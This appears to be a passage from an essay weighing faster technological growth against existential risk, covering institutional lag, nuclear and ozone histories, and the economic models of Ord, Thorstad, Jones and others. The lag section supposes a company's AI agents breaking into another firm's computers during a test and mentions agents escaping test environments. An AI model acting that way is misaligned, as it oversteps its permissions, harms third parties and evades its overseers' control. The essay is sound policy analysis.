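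A defender of the model agreed that competition between states matters but thought neglect of future people mattered more. The United States might pay ten times as much for safety if it cared equally about foreigners, but many thousands of times as much if it cared equally about future Americans. Shulman replied that caring about the future can make a contest worse, because it raises the value of winning. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared totalitarianism in the long run. He added that catastrophe threatens people alive today, so a deal that served only their interests would already provide most of the available safety.

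The history of nuclear arsenals supports Shulman. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The steepest cuts came around the end of the Cold War, when the rivalry was fading and incomes in the former Soviet Union were collapsing. The evidence from pollution is more mixed. Rich countries have cut sulphur dioxide, which harms people near its source, by far more than carbon dioxide, which harms everyone. Reducing existential risk is like reducing carbon dioxide in that most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and later generations.

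Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede part of this, saying that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, which argues that present policy is far from optimal even by standard cost-benefit analysis. They answer that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would have bought. This fairly describes what an advocate of slowing down has to show, but the model does not indicate how severe the real failure is.

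The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 draft on different grounds. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of one of his papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the draft tied risk to consumption when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. The draft's reasoning was that ideas are harmless until people act on them in large numbers. Someone replying in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post that announced Aschenbrenner's first version, admitted a difficulty with this: once people know how to build a certain kind of AI, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

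Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, and it does let technology raise the hazard directly. In the model, however, the planner can still lower the hazard to any level by giving up enough consumption. If a published recipe lets anyone make a weapon at home, that may be impossible however much consumption is given up. Thorstad's objection then becomes a doubt about whether β is larger than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume.

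The curve also takes time to play out. One commenter on the 2019 post noted that its graphs covered centuries, and another agreed that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never come. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one way this could happen. If a transformative AI's values are fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk, nobody may take the precautions that the curve depends on.

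### Why institutions fall behind

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material things usually change first and that the laws and customs adapted to them change later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but the courts kept applying rules that suited small workshops, and most states did not pass laws to compensate injured workers until after 1910.

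In *Cultural Lag as Theory* (1957), Ogburn required anyone who claims a lag to name two things that used to fit each other, show with dates that one changed earlier or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well. This standard makes it harder to call a law a lag just because one dislikes it. Ogburn also thought that lags pile up when inventions come quickly, which is close to premise 4.

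David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting earlier is so hard. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma gets worse when a product spreads faster than evidence about its effects. For example, a product can be in wide use years before a ten-year study of its health effects is finished.

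To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. Control can also fail when the danger is already known. Doctors warned about leaded petrol at a public conference in Washington in 1925, within a few years of its introduction, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Better prediction would have helped less in this case than the political strength to act on it.

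Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the law's failure to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues, he argued that many laws are based on a fixed picture of a technology, and that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at revising them. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing the act in 2024.

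MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse apply the same idea to a much faster future in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and far riskier course.

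If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration: technology speeds up, but people do not think or learn any faster, political terms still last years, and treaties still take years to negotiate. They compare it to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They claim that people would make the faster world's most important decisions under worse conditions, not that this world would be worse overall.

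They accept the idea behind the Kuznets curve, that rising incomes make societies more cautious, but add that this helps only if people get the wealth from advanced AI before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. In an economy that grew very fast, AI could become that dangerous before people get the wealth.

### Measuring the lag with dates

The response lag is the time between when a danger becomes knowable and when an effective safeguard is in force. People can disagree about both dates, so they are worth stating.

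For ozone, the lag begins in 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning. But the original treaty only required rich countries to halve their production by the end of the century, which would have let chlorine in the atmosphere keep rising. Amendments and adjustments in the early 1990s turned the cut into a phase-out, which rich countries largely completed by 1996, for a lag of about 22 years.

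Ozone depletion was a forgiving case because the damage was slow, measurable and reversible, although scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until around 2066. An equally long lag in safeguards could be fatal if humanity could not recover from the first accident.

Safeguards against nuclear weapons took even longer. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968, nearly 30 years after the discovery and 23 after Hiroshima. Five states had tested bombs by then. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Existing arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after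 it opened for signature, and there is still no reliable safeguard against their use.

The response to an AI incident could be much faster. Suppose a company's AI agents break into another firm's computers during a test. The victim notices within days, the company traces the attack to its own agents after a week, and it has stricter controls in force nine weeks after that.

The lag is ten weeks if measured from the attack. But if researchers had warned years earlier that AI agents might escape their test environments, the danger was knowable then, and the true lag is years.

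A company can change its own rules in weeks because, unlike the parties to a treaty, it doesn't need its rivals to agree. The example also depends on a victim noticing within days. An AI agent that did harm without an obvious victim could go undetected for much longer.

### Comparing the lag with the doubling time

A lag of two years may be harmless in one field and disastrous in another. If a capability doubles every T years and the response lag is L years, then by the time the safeguard arrives the capability has grown by a factor of

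2^(L/T)

| Response lag | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 2 | 11 | 64 |
| 5 years | 5.7 | 380 | 33,000 |

If capability doubles every two years, two-year-old rules were written for technology half as capable as today's. If it doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the length of task AI can complete, those rules were written for technology 1/64 as capable. To keep the gap to a factor of 2, legislators would have to act within four months. The bottom right figure assumes that the trend continues for five years, which nobody can guarantee.

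People can reduce this factor through foresight, which shortens the lag, or through restraint, which lengthens the doubling time. An institution that has studied a danger and drafted rules in advance can act sooner. Evidence of a long lag is therefore a direct argument for foresight, but it supports restraint only if people cannot shorten the lag enough.

The factor measures capability, but danger may grow at a different rate. For example, reported production of the two main chlorofluorocarbons was about the same in 1987 as in 1974, so the factor for production was roughly 1. But these gases stay in the air for decades, and their concentration roughly doubled over that period, so someone tracking only production would have thought the problem was under control.

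A lag also changes the optimistic result about growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not include one, but their formulas show roughly what it would do. Suppose people always choose the level of sacrifice that suited the technology of L years ago. With the parameters of the simulation, and well after the hazard has peaked, a growth rate of g makes the hazard e^(1.2·g·L) times higher than the planner intended. Faster growth still shortens the time people spend at each level of technology, so the cumulative risk of passing through a given range is proportional to

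e^(1.2·g·L) / g

The table sets the risk at 2% growth with no lag to 1.

| Response lag | 2% growth | 4% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 13 years | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 30 years | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

When safeguards follow with little or no lag, faster growth is safer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found. With a lag as long as the one between the ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol, doubling today's growth rate still reduces risk, but growing much faster doesn't reduce it further. With a lag as long as the nuclear one, growth of 10% a year more than triples the risk. The safest growth rate is 1/(1.2·L), where L is the lag in years. That is about 6% a year for a 13-year lag and just under 3% for a 30-year one. A century of progress in a decade would mean growth of about 20% a year, which exceeds the safest rate unless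 the lag is shorter than about four years.

These figures are rough, since they rest on the assumptions that society already gives up most of what it could consume and that its policy is otherwise perfect, and they leave out transition risk. But they show that optimists and pessimists can each be right about the mechanism they emphasize, and that much of their disagreement is about how long the lag lasts.

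### Whether AI can shorten the lag

AI may speed up the response to dangers as well as the dangers themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could forecast problems, check arguments and help officials compare policies. It could also help rivals reach agreements. Two governments could each give secret information to AI negotiators that report only the final deal and delete everything else. Better monitoring could let each side verify that the other was complying.

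However, AI can speed up only some of the stages. Suppose a two-year lag consists of one year of research and drafting and one year of votes and ratification. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the lag falls to about 13 months. At a four-month doubling time, capability then grows about tenfold before the safeguard arrives, instead of 64-fold. But if AI also speeds up AI research so that the doubling time falls to two months, capability grows nearly 100-fold, which is worse than the original 64-fold. The outcome depends on whether AI shortens the lag or the doubling time more, proportionally, and nobody has measured its effect on lawmaking as carefully as METR has measured its effect on AI research.

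Help from AI may also come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers, such as a group using AI to seize power, could arise before AI is good enough to manage them. If the group succeeded, it would also control the better AI that came later. Even when suitable AI exists, officials may be unable to use it. In early 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Leaders may also ignore good advice from AI, as they often do from people.

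Governments can remove much of the delay in advance without any AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing now on a trigger for stronger measures, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that governments don't have to argue later about whether the time has come. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews and lets its members tighten the cuts for gases already on its list without ratifying a new treaty each time. They did so in 1990 and 1992. The original agreement took 13 years to reach, and governments first strengthened it less than three years later.

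## How to value the long-run future that is at stake

Premise 5 is that the possible loss outweighs the loss from delay. If every future person counts as much as anyone alive today, both losses are enormous. Which is larger depends on how long the future is likely to last, which in turn depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

### The cost of delay in lives never lived

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space, so the lives people could have lived are lost for every year it takes to reach that stage. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars and that 10 billion people could live around each, giving 10^23 people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, more than ten trillion potential lives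 are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers could run minds like ours, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, even though these figures seem to favour the fastest possible progress, because delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the settled period would last L years, starting D years late loses a fraction D/L of its value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if L is only one billion, a delay of 10 million years loses just 1%. Bostrom therefore held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one in 100 million.

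Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the cost of delay, although, as EA Forum notes, many writers use it for the cost of extinction.

Bostrom ranks safety above speed, but his argument doesn't show that going slower is safer. If existential risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year standstill loses about 1% of the future's expected value, a million times more than the one part in 100 million lost by starting ten years late. Someone who accepts Bostrom's ranking should therefore care about pace almost entirely because of its effect on risk, and going faster can reduce that risk.

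### When being a year ahead helps

Progress also makes life better along the way, but Ord argues that this is not enough reason to want it sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he imagines moving everything forward by a year, including science, institutions and morals, so that humanity reaches each stage a year early. Whether this helps depends on how it affects the date on which humanity ends.

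Suppose humanity has only five years left, each a little better than the one before.

| Year | No change | A year ahead, end date fixed | A year ahead, end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | none |
| Total | 60 | 65 | 50 |

If something outside human control sets the end date, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, people skip a year worth 10 and gain one worth 15. If progress itself causes the end, for example because people invent a weapon that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year early. The first four years are each better by 1, but the fifth, worth 14, is lost, which leaves the original future without its first year.

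The general formulas are in Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If a year is worth v₀ now and v_τ at the end, a small advance of δt years changes the total by

(v_τ − v₀)·δt if the end date is fixed

−v₀·δt if it moves too

The advance is good on average when the probability that the end date is fixed is greater than v₀/v_τ. In the table, that threshold is two-thirds. It would fall to 10% if final years were ten times as good as present ones, and Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

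Neither formula includes the length of the future. For a species that would otherwise last a million years at a high level, a one-year lead is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take a year's work from everyone alive. A lead that disappears before the end avoids the problem of the end date. If a discovery comes a year early but the world later returns to its old schedule, the gain depends on how good life is when the lead runs out.

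Ord also mentions that people who skip a year may skip its danger too, as is the case with state risk. If the present annual hazard is δ and the future is worth V in expectation, skipping a year saves δ·V and loses v₀, the value of a year like the present one. At a hazard of 0.1%, the advance is good if the future is worth more than a thousand such years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result in favour of speed therefore holds despite Ord's objection if the danger is mainly state risk and the future is long. If the danger is instead a fixed amount of transition risk, skipping a year does not reduce it, so nothing offsets the lost year.

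Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He compares one path with the same path shifted a year earlier, so his argument doesn't show that stagnation would be better than progress. It also doesn't count against advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. But Ord points out that if advancing everything together would do harm while advancing certain parts would do good, then advancing the remaining parts would do more harm than advancing everything.

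### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Bostrom's 10 million years assume that a civilisation that survives its early dangers will go on to last for a billion years or more. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed how much changes without that assumption. He extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future, including this century, is

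V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. If they survive, they get this century, worth v, and everything after it, worth v(1−r)/r, which together come to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

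f·r × v/r = f·v

Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but there is less future to save, because a later catastrophe will probably end it anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation at its present value.

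If later centuries are better than this one, the cut is worth more, but the higher the risk, the less the cut is worth. Suppose the Nth century is worth N² times as much as the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% in every century, and about 5 million if it is 0.02%. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, puts the figure at only about 60 centuries in the 20% case even if value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction. But if value grew exponentially for ever, by 25% a century or about 0.2% a year, the expected total would be infinite even at 20% risk. Thorstad finds such growth implausible, partly because a millionfold increase in wealth doesn't make anyone a million times better off.

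Cutting the risk in every future century by 10% doesn't help much either. At 20%, it adds just over half a century.

This objection challenges the argument that reducing risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is very high. Without a further assumption, a very high level of risk weakens the case for reducing it.

### What changes if the danger ends

A time of perils supplies that assumption. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and a much lower r_L in every century afterwards. A safe future is then worth

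V_safe = v(1−r_L)/r_L

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f still raises the chance of surviving it by f·r. People must then survive the other N−1 dangerous centuries to reach the safe period, which they do with probability (1−r)^(N−1). Adding the smaller benefit from the dangerous centuries themselves, Thorstad gets

value of the cut = f·v·[1 − (1−r)^N] + f·r·(1−r)^(N−1)·V_safe

The first term cannot exceed v, so any enormous value must come from the second term. The table shows the value of a 10% cut, in present centuries, when r is 20%.

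| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The danger must end soon, because at this level of risk humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 such centuries. The later risk must also be extremely low. A risk of 0.01% a century is close to the tightest upper bound on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated, so the bottom row describes a world in which man-made existential risk has almost disappeared.

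A world like that is two thousand times safer than one with a 20% risk, so "people will become more careful" is a weak argument for expecting it.

### Whether the danger will end

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. He points out in *High risk, low reward* that people who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. Unless they can explain how people will learn to control it, their own reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

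Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this hope has too little detail to support the claim that existential risk will fall by the required amount. A world government would be responsible for twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, which each have more than 15%. He allows that such a government might care up to twenty times as much about existential risk, but not thousands of times as much. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

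The argument about unity is weaker than it looks, because it includes unity only as a reason to spend more on safety. Rival states also create danger by arming against each other, as Shulman emphasised, and a lasting political settlement could remove the reason for the weapons. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has shown such a settlement is likely within a century or two.

The existential risk Kuznets curve gives another reason to expect safety. Thorstad doubts it partly because of the question of whether consumption or technology causes the risk, but also because safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the earth can also push one towards it, and Ord himself thinks that developing such systems could do more harm than good.

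Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates these natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the total risk this century. An engineered pathogen could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a small colony would hardly stop a hostile superintelligent AI. Settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from one to another, but people will not build them for many millennia, far too late to shorten the dangerous period.

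Thorstad does not answer one major argument, that a superintelligent AI might end the danger by managing all other risks. He says only that the question is too large for his paper. This is a serious gap, because MacAskill notes that almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. Much of that may be transition risk, but getting past it would still leave a risk of about 6% a century. At that rate humanity could expect only about 15 more centuries, so the AI would also have to help reduce the other dangers.

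Another reply is that nobody needs to be confident that the danger will end. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the best case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and otherwise expects risk to stay at 20% forever. To her, the 10% cut is worth about 8 centuries on average, 80 times as much as if she had ruled out the best case. Nearly all of that value comes from a future she thinks unlikely. A 5% chance is an ordinary uncertainty, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But the same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-billion chance of an even larger future, and philosophers do not agree on how to decide when such chances are too small to matter.

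Thorstad has shown that high risk alone doesn't make reducing that risk astronomically valuable, but he hasn't shown that a lasting fall in risk is so unlikely that people should ignore it.

### Whether this is the most influential century

MacAskill asks whether people today can do more good with a given amount of money or effort than people at any other time. By his definition, a time is influential only if it has good opportunities and people who know enough to use them. High risk that nobody could reduce would not make a time influential.

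He thinks the claim is very unlikely before any evidence is considered. If 100 trillion people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten takes evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. He estimates that this ratio is about 3 for a typical clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance. The arguments for our special importance are informal and mostly concern things that have not happened yet. He reasons that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history are more likely to be mistaken than right.

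MacAskill also argues that well-educated Europeans in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have done better to leave money to us, because they believed in witches, accepted slavery and knew nothing about existential risk. Our successors will probably know things that make our priorities look similarly poor. They could also have far more to spend, because money invested at 5% above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

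MacAskill accepts two pieces of evidence that the present is unusually influential. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single group can affect all of humanity, and growth is unusually fast. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 more years the economy would be 10^19 times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be brief, and critical inventions are more likely to arrive during it. MacAskill thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

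MacAskill's starting probability is open to dispute. Treating a person's place in history as random ignores that people alive today know they come early, and that early decisions can rule out later ones. Ord proposed a different starting probability. MacAskill rejects it on technical grounds and says that any advantage of coming early should count as evidence rather than as part of the starting probability. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence.

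Premise 5 can hold even if this isn't the most influential century. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 16 centuries. The same cut would be worth 20 to people who reach the second dangerous century, because they would have one fewer to survive. They would be more influential than us, but our cut would still be worth making. MacAskill's argument affects how people should divide their resources between acting now and saving for later, though saving is useful only if someone survives to spend the savings. It gives little guidance on how fast technology should advance.

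### If possible people count for little

Everything so far gives a future life the same weight as a present one. Suppose instead that people value each later year 1% less than the year before, simply because it is later. A ten-year delay in reaching a much better future then loses about 10% of that future's value, compared with one part in 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce existential risk by several percentage points.

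Economists have good reasons to discount money, which earns interest and matters less to the rich, but these reasons don't apply to wellbeing itself. Ord rejects discounting wellbeing just because it comes later, and cites evidence that people who prefer to receive their own benefits sooner are roughly indifferent to when others receive theirs. Existential risk can have a similar effect to discounting, even for someone with no preference for earlier benefits. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years, so benefits that far away count for about a ninth of their full value.

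Person-affecting views make a larger difference. They hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. They also give little weight to most of the distant future, because almost any major decision changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Those children would not otherwise have existed, so the decision has not made them worse off.

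On a person-affecting view, Bostrom wrote, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten the lives of everyone alive by perhaps 40 years on average. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it no longer outweighs everything else. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still save 83 million lives on average, which is ample reason to look ahead. But the case for a long delay is much weaker, because the people whose interests count would age in the meantime. Bostrom added that some of them might live long enough to benefit from radically better medicine, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh their risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age.

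## How to weigh the benefits of speed against added risk

Faster technological progress brings cures and higher incomes sooner, so some added risk may be worth taking. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much, and their answers range from almost none to 97%. The answers differ mostly because of assumptions that have little to do with how dangerous the technology is.

### Whether science should go faster

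A grant that makes scientific institutions more effective will bring new medicines sooner, but perhaps also the means to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether such a grant does more good than harm. Matt Clancy wrote the paper as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds this kind of work.

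His model adds up the long-run effects of science on incomes and health. Leaving the new dangers aside, he estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against a "time of perils", which faster science brings on sooner. He uses the term only for a period in which man-made pandemics have become more likely.

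If civilisation is certain to survive, the benefits far outweigh the added risk. Clancy calculates that science would have to raise the world's death rate by about 0.15 percentage points to cancel out the benefits. At today's population, that is over 12 million extra deaths every year, compared with an official Covid-19 toll of about seven million in total. A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would have to occur about every seven years to kill as many people. In the forecasting tournament behind Clancy's risk figures, the median expert gave only about a one-in-ten chance of even one man-made pandemic that large by 2100.

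Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future. By Clancy's estimate, the experts in the tournament put the yearly risk 140 times higher than did the superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions. If the experts are right, then in one version of the model people should not accelerate science if they think the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. This threshold is low, since by Thorstad's formula even a civilisation that faces a 20% risk of extinction every century can expect to last another 400 years. If the superforecasters are right and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 14,000 years, and expecting a future that long would require an extinction risk below roughly 0.7% a century.

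Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. If the experts were right, a funder could put the money into something else without anyone having to slow science down. A delay would do the most good if something removed the threat in the meantime, and Clancy suggests that advanced AI might. Otherwise, many of the same deaths would probably happen later.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like and keep the income they have reached. They should carry on as long as

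v < g/δ

In this rule, g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If growth is 10% and risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should stop once v rises from 6 to 10.

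As people get richer, v rises, as on the existential risk Kuznets curve. How quickly it rises again depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when they are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If AI is twice as dangerous, g/δ is only 5, and people should not use it at all, even if γ is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

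His second model avoids this problem by calculating the largest one-off risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or everyone gets faster growth and perhaps a longer life.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
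| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a 10% risk. Longer lives are worth far more, because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones discounts later wellbeing at 1% a year after allowing for births, and a 1% death rate adds the equivalent of another 1%. A steady level of wellbeing is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about as much as a guaranteed 50, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to about 25%.

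Caring more about the future makes this effect stronger. If the discount rate falls slightly below zero, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If the death rate also halves, the risk worth taking rises to 91%. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. He also tries a version in which the number of births stays constant and AI doubles the length of life. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept a 50% risk.

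These large figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If waiting ten years would instead make AI completely safe, the risk worth taking today falls from 25% to just under 5%, counting only the longer lives. With the lower discount rate, it falls from 91% to about 5%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and says that his calculations apply once it no longer can. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile for certain parameter values.

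If AI is coming anyway, people can also pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. He also assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million, as US government agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

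Jones's result depends heavily on his guess about how well the spending would work. If a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, the best share to spend would be 7.2%, and if spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes, the best amount would be zero. Across ten million runs with varied inputs, the average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them the best amount was zero. Even 1% would be about ten thousand times the share that Ord estimated the world was spending. The calculation supports paying for safeguards but does not address whether to slow down.

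### When the danger grows with the economy

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth after AI takes over the important decisions, and how much she would pay to avoid that risk. They expect companies to hand decisions to AI to avoid losing to competitors that do, and they expect the change to be irreversible.

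In their best scenario, "cornucopia", AI does all the work and its goals match what is good for people. Growth could then approach the historical growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. In the bad scenarios, the AI has other goals and people die out, either immediately or later. The later extinction might happen because the AI acquires a new ability or because a danger has been building up unnoticed.

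Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a lot to lower even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if she could not eliminate the risk. This result, like Jones's, requires a ceiling on wellbeing. Without one, the wealth of cornucopia can outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot for safety. Jones's second model suggests that much longer lives could also make her more willing to take the risk.

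A ceiling on wellbeing matters even more if danger rises with output. Suppose, for illustration, that output grows at 25% a year, and that the hazard rate starts at 0.01% a year and rises in proportion to output. After nine years people are ten times richer, and cumulative risk is only about 0.4%. After 31 years they are 2,500 times richer, but their chance of having survived is only 37%. If γ is 2, the first tenfold increase provides 90% of all the wellbeing that growth can ever add, so nearly all the danger comes in later years, which can add only the remaining 10%.

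Slower growth would not solve this, because this is state risk, which builds up over time. At 2% a year, the same tenfold increase would take 115 years and carry a cumulative risk of 4.5%. It would be better to grow fast and then stop, while spending enough on safety to reduce the remaining hazard. That would require people to still be in charge, because they could not stop growth after handing control to an AI that kept expanding the economy.

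### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths as a reason against delaying superintelligence, because it might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He deliberately adopts a person-affecting view and considers only the interests of people who already exist.

Critics of AI often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while everyone alive today is going to die. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill her or give her many healthy years, but if she delays, her small daily risk of dying adds up.

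In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, or never launch it. Launching raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

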